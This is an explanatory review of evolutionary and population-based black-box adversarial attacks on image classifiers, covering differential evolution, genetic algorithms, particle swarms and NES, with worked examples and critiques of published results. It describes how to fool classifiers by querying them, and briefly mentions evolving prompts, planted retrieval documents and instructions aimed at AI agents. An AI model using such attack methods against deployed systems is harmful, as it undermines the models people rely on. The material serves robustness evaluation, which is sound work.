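# Population-based and evolutionary search for black-box adversarial attacks: query cost, coordination between perturbations and convergence

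## What is a black-box adversarial attack, and how does a population search for one?

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to the input of a trained machine-learning model that makes the model give a wrong output. For example, an attacker might alter a photograph's pixels so slightly that a person still sees a horse, but the classifier returns "cat". In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot inspect the model and learns about it only by submitting inputs and observing its outputs. One way to find a working change is evolutionary search, which keeps a set of candidate changes, tests each on the model, and builds new candidates from those that came closest to success. The attack takes place after training, and Silva and Najafirad (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*, classify such attacks as evasion, as opposed to poisoning, in which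 the attacker corrupts the training data.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example and the alteration a perturbation. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the usual definition in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. For a natural input $x$, a distance measure $D$ and a small number $\varepsilon$, an input $x'$ is an adversarial example if $D(x, x') \le \varepsilon$ and the model misclassifies $x'$. Many papers also require that the model classify $x$ correctly. The limit $\varepsilon$ reflects the assumption that so small a change does not alter the input's true class.

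A search needs more than a yes or no. It needs a number that tells how near a failed attempt came, and the common choice is the margin: the true class's score minus the highest other score. With $f_k(x)$ for the model's score for class $k$ and $y$ for the true class,

$$m(x') = f_y(x') - \max_{k \ne y} f_k(x').$$

If "horse" scores 0.70 and the runner-up "deer" 0.20, the margin is 0.50. If the scores move to 0.41 and 0.44, the margin is −0.03 and the attack has worked. For a perturbation $\delta$ of an image with $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1, the attacker's problem is

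$$\min_{\delta}\ m(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n,$$

where the last condition keeps the result a valid image and $\|\delta\|_p$ measures the size of the change. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) adds a query budget, the largest number of inputs the attacker may submit. The attack succeeds if it reaches a negative margin within the budget and otherwise fails.

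Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe an older formulation that minimises the distance itself while requiring the model to give the wrong label. That requirement is awkward to handle directly, so attackers replace it with a loss term, minimise a weighted sum of distance and loss, and tune the weight. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, combine the two approaches. They maximise $-\log p_y(x+\delta) - \alpha\|\delta\|_2^2$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class, while keeping every value of $\delta$ between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. A fixed limit yields a success rate at that limit, while minimising distance yields a typical smallest distance, and neither result can be converted into the other.

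As Carlini and Wagner point out, an attack gives only an upper bound on robustness. An adversarial example proves that the model fails at that distance from the original input, but a poor search can miss examples that exist.

### Measuring the change

Most work on images uses one of three measures of size. $L_0$ counts the positions where the input has changed. $L_2$ is ordinary Euclidean length, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any one value, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$. They disagree sharply about what counts as small. Take a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, 150,528 values in all. Shifting every value by 0.01 gives an $L_\infty$ size of only 0.01, but an $L_2$ size of about 3.9 and the largest possible $L_0$. Switching a single value from 0 to 1 gives 1 on all three. A limit on $L_0$ therefore leads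 to a few conspicuous pixels, and a limit on $L_\infty$ to faint noise everywhere. (Carlini and Wagner count $L_0$ in pixels, so that a change in any of the three colours counts once. Other papers count single values.)

The limit on perturbation size, $\varepsilon$, can matter more than the algorithm. Zarzecki and Arabas ran seven population methods against a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, no method succeeded on any image in the settings they report. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, with a light penalty on size, success rates ran from 85% to 100%. These rates differ in steps of five percentage points, which suggests about twenty images, so small differences between methods mean little. A limit of 0.2 is also generous, because it lets each pixel value change by a fifth of its range. That is about three times the 16/255 that *Keep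 It Real* (2025), a study of defences based on image compression, treats as a high perturbation.

None of these norms closely matches human perception, and outside images they may be the wrong constraint. An altered malicious program, for instance, has to keep working. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits are a highly restricted model of real threats. They defend the limits on the grounds that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too, though robustness under them doesn't guarantee robustness beyond them.

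The attack described so far is untargeted, because any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a class $t$ in advance and minimises $\max_{k \ne t} f_k(x') - f_t(x')$, which is negative when $t$ has the highest score. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives Carlini and Wagner's version, in which a parameter $\kappa$ sets how far the attacker wants $t$ to lead. At $\kappa = 0$ the example is barely across the boundary, and another slight change may undo it. Targeted attacks are harder because only one label counts as success, whereas an untargeted attack on a model with 1,000 classes can end in any of 999. Difficulty also varies with the target, so Carlini and Wagner report results for the easiest, the hardest and a random wrong class.

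### What the attacker can see

The method for solving this optimisation problem depends on what information the attacker can get. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, the rates at which the margin changes with each input value. In a score-based attack, the attacker submits inputs and receives the class scores or probabilities. In a decision-based attack, the attacker receives only the final answer, such as a label or a speech recogniser's transcript. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model on similar data and attacks it with full access, relying on the fact that adversarial examples for one model often fool another. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "no-box" for the extreme case in which the attacker cannot query the target at all.

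According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), the best score-based attacks can succeed with dozens of queries where decision-based attacks need thousands. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) also treats score-based attacks as generally stronger and harder to defend against. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) argued for decision-based attacks because deployed systems seldom reveal their scores. They also thought these attacks were harder to block by accident. A little randomness in the model spoils a numerical estimate built from scores, and hiding the gradient stops a white-box attack that depends on it, but a decision-based attack uses only the model's answer, which the model has to return.

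### What it costs to do without gradients

For a white-box attacker one backward pass through the network gives the derivative of the margin with respect to every pixel value at once. A score-based attacker could try to rebuild the same information by finite differences, nudging one value up and down by a small step $h$ and comparing:

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{m(x + h e_i) - m(x - h e_i)}{2h},$$

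where $e_i$ is the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. That takes two queries per value. The 224 × 224 × 3 image has 150,528 values, so one gradient estimate costs 301,056 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradient steps. Chen and colleagues made the same count for a network with inputs of 299 × 299 × 3 and arrived at 536,406 evaluations. They put one evaluation at tens of milliseconds on a single graphics processor. At 20 milliseconds each, the first gradient would take about three hours.

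They avoided this by estimating and updating only a small batch of coordinates at a time. Another approach is to estimate the gradient from random directions, which Zarzecki and Arabas say cuts queries by two to three orders of magnitude. Most evolutionary methods use no explicit gradient and only need to know which of several candidates did better. Zarzecki and Arabas allowed each run 500 candidates in each of 500 iterations, or 250,000 queries for a whole attack, which is still fewer than a single finite-difference gradient needs at this image size.

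### One generation, step by step

*Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general loop. The algorithm keeps a population of candidates, selects parents by fitness, varies them to produce offspring, and picks the next population from the parents and offspring together. Fitness is the number used to rank candidates. In an attack, it is usually the margin, often with a penalty for the size of the perturbation.

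In this invented example, the untouched image has a margin of 0.65, and the perturbation limit is $L_\infty \le 0.03$. The algorithm samples four random perturbations within the limit, A to D, adds each to the image, and queries the model once for each. Ranked by margin, the order is C, A, B, D, so C and A become parents. Variation then produces two children. E combines the top half of C with the bottom half of A, F does the reverse, and both get a little random noise. Both parents are within the limit, so only the noise can push a child past it, and the algorithm clips any excess. Two more queries give the children's margins.

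| Candidate | Origin | Margin | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | random | 0.41 | stays |
| B | random | 0.58 | out |
| C | random | 0.22 | stays |
| D | random | 0.66 | out |
| E | top of C, bottom of A, noise | 0.09 | joins |
| F | top of A, bottom of C, noise | 0.35 | joins |

The new population is E, C, F and A. After six queries, the best margin has fallen from 0.65 to 0.09. The attack has not yet succeeded, so the search produces the next generation from this population. If a child of E and C then has a margin of −0.03, the attack has succeeded and the search stops. Real attacks run the same loop with far more candidates and generations.

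Each generation uses one query per new candidate, whatever the size of the image, which is why the search needs fewer queries than finite differences. Larger images can still require more generations. F did worse than C, its better parent, so combining useful halves of two candidates does not reliably produce a useful candidate. The algorithm ranked the candidates entirely by the model's scores. It could not have ranked them from labels alone, because the model labelled all six "horse".

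The standard argument for keeping several candidates is that a search which improves only one can get stuck in a local optimum, a point that no small step improves even though better points exist elsewhere. Zarzecki and Arabas tested this by running a simple one-candidate search on the same images with many random seeds. The runs ended with different perturbations of different quality, and they conclude that the problem has many local optima. That is plausible, but the runs could also have ended at different points in one connected region of successful perturbations, because the search stops growing the perturbation at the first misclassification and then only trims it.

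### Families and history

The four common families of methods in this literature differ mainly in how they make new candidates. A genetic algorithm recombines parts of selected parents and mutates the result at random. Differential evolution adds the scaled difference between two members of the population to a third, and keeps the result only if it is better than the member it would replace. Particle swarm optimisation moves each candidate through the search space with a velocity that is adjusted towards the candidate's own best position so far and the best position the swarm has found. An evolution strategy samples candidates from a probability distribution and shifts the distribution towards the better ones.

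Population-based attacks on image classifiers began with the One Pixel Attack of 2017, which used differential evolution, and GenAttack of 2018, which used a genetic algorithm. Dong and colleagues credit these two with the basic formulation that many later attacks share. The method soon spread to other kinds of input, including sentences in 2018, through word substitution, and speech recognisers and malware detectors in 2019. An image attack from 2019 used CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, which adapts the shape of its sampling distribution as well as its position. Evolutionary attacks that use only the classifier's output labels followed, including SparseEvo in 2022 and EvoIBA in 2024. By October 2026, when Dong and colleagues surveyed the field, researchers were also evolving prompts for language models, documents planted for retrieval systems to find, and instructions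 aimed at software agents.

The main criticism in their survey is that published studies often change several factors at once, so it is hard to tell what evolution itself contributed. An attack's success depends on how it represents candidates, how it defines fitness, how good the feedback is and how many queries it may make. The survey is favorable to evolutionary methods, which gives this criticism some weight.

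### Why evaluators run these attacks

A defender has no obvious need for black-box attacks. Carlini and colleagues hold that a defence should withstand an attacker who knows everything about it, and robustness to white-box attack implies robustness to black-box attack. The trouble is that white-box attacks mostly follow gradients, and gradients can mislead. In gradient masking a model's gradients are useless to the attack although adversarial examples exist nearby, so the model looks robust and is not. This can happen by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found gradients of exactly zero in trained classifiers of voting data, and traced them to the limits of floating-point arithmetic in models that had become completely confident. *Keep It Real* describes a compression-based defence that holds up against gradients computed through it and fails under black-box attack. (The black-box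 attack there was a form of projected gradient descent, not an evolutionary search.)

Carlini and colleagues use this as a diagnostic. An attack without gradients has less information than one with them, so it should almost always do worse, both on individual inputs and on average. If it does better, that is strong evidence of gradient masking. Evaluators now run versions of this check. *FrameShield* (2025) tested a defence for video anomaly detectors against an evolution-strategy attack and a white-box attack, and the black-box attack did less damage, as expected. *Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity* (2024) used AutoAttack, a standard suite of three white-box attacks and one black-box attack, and the black-box attack found no additional adversarial examples.

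A pass on this test is weaker evidence than a failure, because a black-box attack also does worse when it has too few queries or poor settings. A score-based attack can also fail when a model's probabilities have saturated at exactly 1 and 0, because the margin computed from them is then as flat as the gradient and the search cannot rank its candidates. Carlini and colleagues make a similar point about defences that threshold their outputs, so they advise adding at least one attack that uses only labels. They also found that the gradient-free attacks of 2019 did badly against models that add randomness to each answer, where a candidate may rank first by luck.

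## How do genetic algorithms, differential evolution and particle swarms build an attack?

Setting up an evolutionary attack means choosing how to encode a candidate perturbation as a list of numbers, how to score candidates (their fitness), how to make new ones and which ones to keep. Some of the gains that papers credit to evolution come from the encoding or the starting population.

### Differential evolution and the One Pixel Attack

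*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) gives a simple example of differential evolution. The attacker can change a single pixel by any amount, so each candidate is five numbers: the pixel's column and row, and its new red, green and blue values. The fitness is one class probability instead of the margin. In a targeted attack, the search raises the probability of the chosen class. In the paper's untargeted attack on ImageNet, it lowers the probability of the true class.

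To make a new candidate, the algorithm picks three members of the population at random, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and computes

$$v = a + F(b - c),$$

where $F$ is a fixed scale, 0.5 in this attack. Here is the calculation for three invented candidates on an image of 32 × 32 pixels:

| | Column | Row | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 10 | 20 | 200 | 40 | 90 |
| $b$ | 18 | 12 | 250 | 100 | 30 |
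| $c$ | 12 | 16 | 150 | 60 | 70 |
| $0.5(b-c)$ | 3 | −2 | 50 | 20 | −20 |
| $v$ | 13 | 18 | 250 | 60 | 70 |

The new candidate paints the pixel at column 13, row 18 a strong red. The algorithm queries the model once with that image and compares $v$ with a single existing candidate, the one that holds the same place in the list. The better of the two survives. (The paper prints a plus sign between $b$ and $c$. This is almost certainly a slip, since with a plus the example would land on row 34 of a 32-row image.)

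The difference $b - c$ also sets the step size, so the steps are large while the candidates are scattered and shrink as they cluster, without any change to the parameters. Su and colleagues also value the one-to-one contest because it prevents a single good candidate from displacing the whole population in one generation. They left out differential evolution's usual crossover step, which mixes the numbers in $v$ with those of the candidate it challenges.

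The attack used 400 candidates and at most 100 generations, so one run could take about 40,000 queries. The main tests used Kaggle's version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attack fooled three networks on 68.71%, 72.85% and 63.53% of images. On ImageNet it fooled AlexNet, an older network, on 16.04% of 150 images. The ImageNet search had the same query limit but about fifty times as many pixel positions to search.

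The reported success rate of the one-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 has fallen over time. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) records an early claim of success on 70.97% of images, with an average confidence of 97.47% in the wrong label. The current version of the one-pixel paper gives 68.36% and 73.22%. That success rate is still too generous, because the Kaggle set contains blurred, rotated and otherwise degraded images, and the sample included images that the networks already got wrong. When Su and colleagues used the original CIFAR-10 test set and kept only correctly classified images, the rates fell to 22.60%, 35.20% and 31.40%. The average, just under 30%, is still striking for one pixel but is less than half the rate in the abstract. They had also modified two of the networks slightly, so the cleaner images may not explain the whole drop.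 *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) likewise counts only images that the model classified correctly beforehand.

It is also unclear how much of the success is due to differential evolution. Su and colleagues ran a baseline that recolours random pixels, and it succeeded on 49.70%, 41.72% and 15.57% of the Kaggle images. Differential evolution did better, especially on the third network, but the paper describes the baseline's budget in two ways, as 100 random tries per image and as 80,000 evaluations for both methods. If the baseline had only 100 tries, the gap is weak evidence for the search rule. The baseline does show that on two of the three networks vulnerable pixels are common enough to find by chance.

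*Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) also criticized the One Pixel Attack for testing only one simple variant, with a constant $F$ and no crossover, and for using a fitness function that did not penalize garish pixels. Zarzecki and Arabas have since compared four variants on perturbations of the whole image. In their first listed results for CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 0.01 per value, plain differential evolution succeeded in 2.60% of attacks and JADE, a variant that adapts its own settings, in 1.30%. All of these successes have a recorded query count of 1, so they came from the random starting population and the choice of variant made no difference. At limits of 0.1 and 0.2, most of their methods fooled the classifier on the majority of images.

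### GenAttack, a genetic algorithm for whole images

An attack that changes the whole image slightly needs much longer candidates, with one number for every colour value. *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a genetic algorithm for this case. The attack is targeted and may change each value by at most $\delta_{max}$. It works as follows.

1. The algorithm makes $N$ candidates by adding uniform random noise between $-\delta_{max}$ and $\delta_{max}$ to every value of the original image.
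2. It queries the model with each candidate $x$ and computes the fitness $F(x) = \log f_t(x) - \log \sum_{j \ne t} f_j(x)$, where $f_t$ is the probability of the target class. If the model gives the fittest candidate the target label, the attack ends.
3. It copies the fittest candidate unchanged into the next generation, a practice called elitism. For each remaining place it draws two parents, choosing candidate $i$ with probability $e^{F_i/\tau} / \sum_j e^{F_j/\tau}$. A low value of the temperature $\tau$ concentrates the choice on the best candidates.
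4. It builds a child value by value, taking each value from the first parent with probability $p$ and from the second with probability $1-p$.
5. It mutates the child by adding noise between $-\alpha\delta_{max}$ and $\alpha\delta_{max}$ to a randomly chosen share $\rho$ of its values. Then it clips anything that has moved more than $\delta_{max}$ from the original image.

If three candidates have fitness −1, −2 and −4, and $\tau = 1$, their selection probabilities are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, so the best candidate is the most likely to be chosen but the others still can be. The paper defines $p$ as the first parent's fitness divided by the sum of both parents' fitness. If the first two candidates become parents, $p$ is −1/−3, so the better parent would supply only a third of the child. The formula makes sense only for positive numbers, and this fitness stays negative until the target class has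 more than half the probability, when the attack has already succeeded. Weighting the parents by their selection probabilities instead would make the better one supply about 73% of the child.

Mutation has a cost that changes during the search. Large random changes help at first, when almost any direction may be an improvement, and later they mostly spoil what the search has found. GenAttack therefore counts plateaus, adding one to a counter $k$ whenever the best fitness has failed to improve for 100 consecutive generations, and sets

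$$\rho = \max(0.1,\ 0.5 \times 0.9^k), \qquad \alpha = \max(0.15,\ 0.4 \times 0.9^k).$$

At the start, the algorithm mutates half of the values by up to 40% of the limit. After five plateaus, it mutates about 30% of them by up to 24%. The mutation range reaches its minimum at the tenth plateau, and the mutation rate reaches its minimum at the sixteenth. Alzantot and colleagues used this schedule only on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they kept a fixed mutation rate of 0.05. In all these experiments, they settled on a population of six to save queries.

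For ImageNet, the algorithm also uses shorter candidates. It evolves noise on a coarser grid, then smoothly enlarges the noise to the size of the image, so each number changes a small block of neighbouring pixels. The reported reduced size is 96. If that is the side of the grid, as seems likely, each candidate has 27,648 numbers instead of 268,203.

The main comparison was with ZOO, the attack that estimates the gradient a few coordinates at a time. Each cell gives the success rate and the median number of queries among successful attacks.

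| Data | ZOO | GenAttack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98%, 2,118,222 | 100%, 996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3%, 2,064,798 | 96.5%, 804 |
| ImageNet | 18%, 2,611,456 | 100%, 11,081 |

The genetic algorithm needed 2,568 times fewer queries than ZOO on CIFAR-10 and about 236 times fewer on ImageNet. The ImageNet ratio compares different sets of images, since ZOO's median covers only the 18 in 100 on which it succeeded. Without the coarse grid and the mutation schedule, the genetic algorithm needed 97,493 queries on ImageNet, about 27 times fewer than ZOO, so the two additions supplied the remaining factor of nine. Alzantot and colleagues took the coarse grid from AutoZOOM, a successor to ZOO that estimates gradients rather than using evolutionary search.

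GenAttack's advantage is much smaller against better gradient estimators. On the same ImageNet network, Alzantot and colleagues report 11,081 queries for GenAttack, 13,099 for AutoZOOM and 14,737 for a method by Ilyas and colleagues that estimates the gradient from random directions. GenAttack used 15% fewer queries than AutoZOOM and 25% fewer than the other method. AutoZOOM's perturbations were also much larger at its reported query count, so the comparison favors AutoZOOM. A 25% reduction is useful, but it does not show that following an estimated gradient is hopeless without access to the model.

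GenAttack did well against defences that block gradients. It succeeded on 89% of ImageNet images protected by JPEG compression, where ZOO succeeded on none, although the limit for that test was 0.15 instead of 0.05. It needed more queries against a defence that drops half the pixels at random and reconstructs the picture, because it had to average 32 queries for every candidate. Against that defence, it reached 70% success on CIFAR-10 with a median of about 188,000 queries.

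### Changing the fitness and the operators

GenAttack's fitness takes no account of the size of the perturbation beyond the fixed limit. Chen, Su and colleagues (2019), in *POBA-GA*, put size into the fitness, but only after the first success. Until then the algorithm maximises the negative of the margin. Once a candidate fools the model, the fitness becomes

$$\phi = p_{wrong} - p_{true} - \frac{\alpha}{Z_{max}} Z(\delta),$$

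where $p_{wrong}$ is the probability of the winning wrong class, $Z(\delta)$ measures the perturbation, and $Z_{max}$ is the largest value of $Z$ in the population at the first success. (This $\alpha$ is a weight on size, which they set to 3, and has nothing to do with GenAttack's mutation range.) The delay makes sense because a penalty applied from the outset would favour small perturbations that achieve nothing.

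The measure $Z$ passes each pixel's change through an S-shaped curve and adds up the results. Chen, Su and colleagues argue that people hardly notice the difference between two very faint changes or two very strong ones, but do notice it between moderate ones. In a test on the network VGG19 with 5,000 queries per image, ranking by $Z$ produced perturbations about a quarter smaller than ranking by $L_2$, even as measured by $L_2$. The success rate was 96% with both measures.

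Against VGG19 on ImageNet, POBA-GA succeeded on 96% of images, with an average of 536 queries to the first success and 3,786 in total. It therefore spent most of its queries shrinking a perturbation that already worked. AutoZOOM succeeded on every image but took 1,686 queries. In the same experiments, ZOO used 4,324 queries on CIFAR-10, nearly 480 times fewer than Alzantot and colleagues had measured, which casts doubt on the large query reductions reported for GenAttack relative to ZOO. Part of that gap must come from the task, since POBA-GA's comparison is untargeted. Still, comparisons with ZOO's query count are hard to interpret without knowing how the experimenters ran ZOO.

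As written, POBA-GA's selection has the same flaw as GenAttack's crossover. Each candidate's chance of becoming a parent equals its share of the total fitness. Before the first success every fitness is negative, so worse candidates get higher chances. Two candidates at −0.2 and −0.6, for example, would get 25% and 75%. The algorithm limits the damage by pooling parents and children after breeding and keeping the fittest. Its unusual mutation multiplies a few values of the perturbation by random factors between 0 and 2, so it can never change a value's sign or start changing a pixel that the candidate left alone. New combinations of pixels have to come from crossover among the first generation's perturbations, which may be why POBA-GA varies the strength, number and size of the noise points in that generation.

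Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper (2022), in *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances*, made different choices in an untargeted method they call QuEry Attack. It minimises

$$f_y(x') - \max_{k \ne y} f_k(x') + \lambda \|x' - x\|_2,$$

which is the margin plus a penalty on size, with $\lambda = 1$. The scores are the network's raw outputs before it converts them to probabilities. Here the penalty applies from the first generation and the search stops at the first success, the reverse of POBA-GA. It probably does little. The operators set almost every altered value to the full limit, up or down, so the penalty mostly reflects how many values have changed, and if the starting pattern covers the whole image it hardly separates one candidate from another.

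The larger changes are in the operators, several of which come from Square Attack, a random search that keeps a single candidate and repaints squares of it. QuEry Attack starts from vertical stripes one pixel wide, each at the upper or lower limit, because convolutional networks are especially sensitive to such patterns. Mutation shifts a random square, which at first covers a tenth of the image (71 pixels on a side in a 224 × 224 image) and shrinks as the query count rises. To choose each parent, the algorithm draws 25 of the 70 candidates at random and takes the best. This tournament uses only the ranking, so it works with negative fitness values, but it strongly favors the best candidate, which wins 36% of tournaments.

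### Particle swarms

A particle swarm discards no candidates but keeps moving them all. Mosli, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *They Might NOT Be Giants*, encode each candidate, or particle, as a complete altered image, $x_i$, with a velocity $v_i$ of the same length. The standard update is

$$v_i \leftarrow w v_i + c_1 r_1 (g - x_i) + c_2 r_2 (b_i - x_i), \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + v_i,$$

where $g$ is the best position the swarm has found, $b_i$ is the particle's own best, $r_1$ and $r_2$ are fresh random numbers between 0 and 1, and $w$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are weights. Consider a single pixel value of 0.52 with velocity 0.01. Let the swarm's best have 0.55 at that pixel and the particle's own best 0.51, and take $w = 0.7$, $c_1 = c_2 = 2$, $r_1 = 0.3$ and $r_2 = 0.5$. The new velocity is 0.007 + 0.018 − 0.010 = 0.015, and the pixel moves to 0.535.

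The AdversarialPSO attack uses only the sign of the velocity. In the example, it would raise the pixel by a fixed step multiplied by a random number, then clip the result to the allowed distance from the original. The fitness is the change in the model's confidence minus a small penalty on $L_2$ size. The swarm starts from copies of the image with a random subset of values changed.

Mosli and colleagues report success rates of 99.6% on CIFAR-10, 96.3% on MNIST and 82.0% on ImageNet. They chose particle swarms because the method converges quickly on a good solution. It may be slow to find the best one, but an attacker needs only one that works. The risk is premature convergence, since every particle is pulled towards the same point $g$.

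Lapid and colleagues later compared this attack with their own and with Square Attack. The cleanest comparison is on ImageNet with Inception-v3, because they did not rerun AdversarialPSO on their other ImageNet networks. The table gives success rates and median queries over 200 images, with the $L_\infty$ limit in steps of 1/255.

| Attack | Limit 24 | Limit 18 | Limit 12 | Limit 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
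| QuEry Attack | 100%, 1 | 100%, 2 | 100%, 22 | 99.5%, 276 |
| Square Attack | 100%, 5 | 100%, 8 | 95.5%, 32 | 99.0%, 263 |
| AdversarialPSO | 98.5%, 51 | 98.5%, 69 | 97%, 102 | 95%, 285 |

A median of one query means that for at least half of the images, the first striped picture fooled the network before any evolution took place. Lapid and colleagues acknowledge this and stress how much the starting pattern matters. At the tightest limit, where the attacks have to search, the medians are within 22 queries of one another, and Square Attack, which uses a single candidate, has the lowest.

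The table may well understate what the rival attacks can do. Any perturbation within a small limit is also within a larger one, so a well-tuned attack should not get worse as the limit grows. Yet on CIFAR-10 with Inception-v3, Square Attack's success rate falls from 95.5% at a limit of 6 to 89.5% at 24, and on MNIST, AdversarialPSO's falls from 99% at 60 to 76% at 80. Bad settings or faulty code would explain both drops, and Lapid and colleagues themselves complain of losing weeks to broken software.

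### When crossover helps and when it breaks things

Crossover works well when the useful parts of a perturbation sit in separate regions and act independently. Suppose an image has a margin of 0.60. Perturbation A lowers it by 0.35 through the top half of the image and 0.05 through the bottom half, leaving 0.20. Perturbation B lowers it by 0.05 through the top and 0.30 through the bottom, leaving 0.25. The child with A's top and B's bottom has a margin of −0.05 and fools the model, while the opposite child has a margin of 0.50. When effects add up like this, the children's margins always have the same sum as the parents', here 0.45. Crossover therefore leaves the average margin unchanged but can spread the margins further apart, and selection keeps the candidates with the lower ones. With mutation alone, the search would have to find B's bottom half again from scratch.

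Now suppose that each half of A lowers the margin by only 0.05 on its own, but the two together lower it by 0.40 because the model reacts to the combination. Suppose B works the same way with a different pattern. Both parents have a margin of 0.20, but if the borrowed halves don't work together, both children go back up to 0.50 because crossover has split the combinations that worked. Whether crossover is worth its queries depends on how often regions of an image interact in this way.

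The crossover method also matters. GenAttack and POBA-GA use uniform crossover, which chooses a parent separately for every value or pixel. If a perturbation depends on a patch of 3 × 3 pixels and the choice is even, the chance that either of two complementary children inherits the whole patch is 1 in 256. QuEry Attack uses two-point crossover, which lays the image out row by row as one line, picks two cut points and swaps everything between them. On a 32 × 32 image, the same patch would survive in one of the children about seven times in eight. Lapid and colleagues also tried one cut point and found that two worked better. GenAttack's coarse grid may reduce the problem, since each value there controls a block of about 3 × 3 pixels, but the GenAttack paper does not test this explanation.

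These calculations assume that the parents differ throughout the patch. In a population of six with an elite member, the candidates soon become nearly identical, so crossing them has little effect, good or bad.

Crossover can fail even when a candidate is only five numbers, because the effect of a pixel's colour depends on its position. If one single-pixel candidate supplies the column and another the row, the child changes a pixel that neither parent tested, where a colour that worked elsewhere may do nothing. Particle swarms have a related difficulty, because moving one solution towards another partly averages the two. If one successful perturbation brightens a pixel and another darkens it, the point halfway between them can leave the pixel unchanged.

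There is little experimental evidence on crossover. Alzantot and colleagues varied the population size and the mutation rate, but neither they nor Lapid and colleagues report a run without crossover. Chen, Su and colleagues varied how often parents cross in POBA-GA, and fitness rose fastest when parents always crossed. But mutation in POBA-GA is so rare that a pair that skips crossover usually produces exact copies of both parents, which wastes two queries. Their experiment therefore compares crossover with doing nothing, and it would be more useful to compare it with a good mutation.

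In *Evolution Attack On Neural Networks*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2019) compared a simple genetic algorithm with three evolution strategies. CMA-ES did best on small classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They attribute this to CMA-ES estimating which values of the perturbation should change together, whereas a simple genetic algorithm treats every value as independent.

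## How do evolution strategies learn where to sample?

CMA-ES can learn which values should change together because it carries its sampling distribution from one generation to the next. This distribution sets the centre around which the next candidates are drawn, and how far and in which directions they are scattered. Like other evolution strategies, CMA-ES keeps only the distribution and discards every candidate once it is scored, whereas a genetic algorithm keeps its best candidates.

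### A gradient from random pairs

The simplest such distribution is a round cloud. Natural evolution strategies (NES), in the form that attackers use, draw each candidate as $x + \sigma u$, where $x$ is the current image, $\sigma$ is a fixed width and $u$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. NES then lowers the average margin over the whole cloud,

$$J(x) = \mathbb{E}_u\,[\,m(x + \sigma u)\,].$$

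The gradient of this average needs no access to the model's internals. For any distribution, it equals the average of the margin times the gradient of the log density, and for this cloud the second factor is $u/\sigma$. So

$$\nabla J(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_u\,[\,m(x+\sigma u)\,u\,].$$

Estimating this directly is very noisy. If the margin is 0.65 and $\sigma$ is 0.001, each candidate contributes its direction multiplied by about 650, and nearly all of that has to cancel. NES therefore draws candidates in opposite pairs, $u$ and $-u$, so that the part they share cancels at once:

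$$g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\,m(x+\sigma u_i) - m(x-\sigma u_i)\,\right] u_i.$$

The estimate costs $2n$ queries for $n$ pairs. Take an invented image with only two values and a margin of 0.50. Near it the margin has slope (2, −1), which the attacker does not know. With $\sigma = 0.01$ and two pairs:

| $u$ | Margin at $x+\sigma u$ | Margin at $x-\sigma u$ | Difference times $u$ |
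|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.5) | 0.515 | 0.485 | (0.030, 0.015) |
| (−0.4, 1.2) | 0.480 | 0.520 | (0.016, −0.048) |

The last column sums to (0.046, −0.033), and dividing by $2n\sigma = 0.04$ gives (1.15, −0.825). This estimate is shorter than the true slope, but it points within about 9 degrees of it and has both signs right. An attack under an $L_\infty$ limit uses only the signs, so it lowers the first value and raises the second by a fixed step. A step of 0.01 reduces the margin to 0.47.

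Ordinary finite differences would also have needed four queries here and given the exact slope. NES saves queries when the image has hundreds of thousands of values and $n$ stays at a few dozen.

### NES against ZOO

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) used this estimator for targeted attacks on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier with 268,203 input values. It set $\sigma$ to 0.001, the population to 50, the step to 0.01 and the $L_\infty$ limit to 0.05. It is unclear whether the 50 counts queries or pairs, so one step may have taken 100 queries. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images with random target classes, with a median of 11,550 queries. That median is about 2% of the 536,406 queries needed to estimate a single full gradient by finite differences. A first draft, *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*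 (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), gives a mean of 24,780 queries at the same success rate. If the runs are comparable, a minority of images accounted for much of the total.

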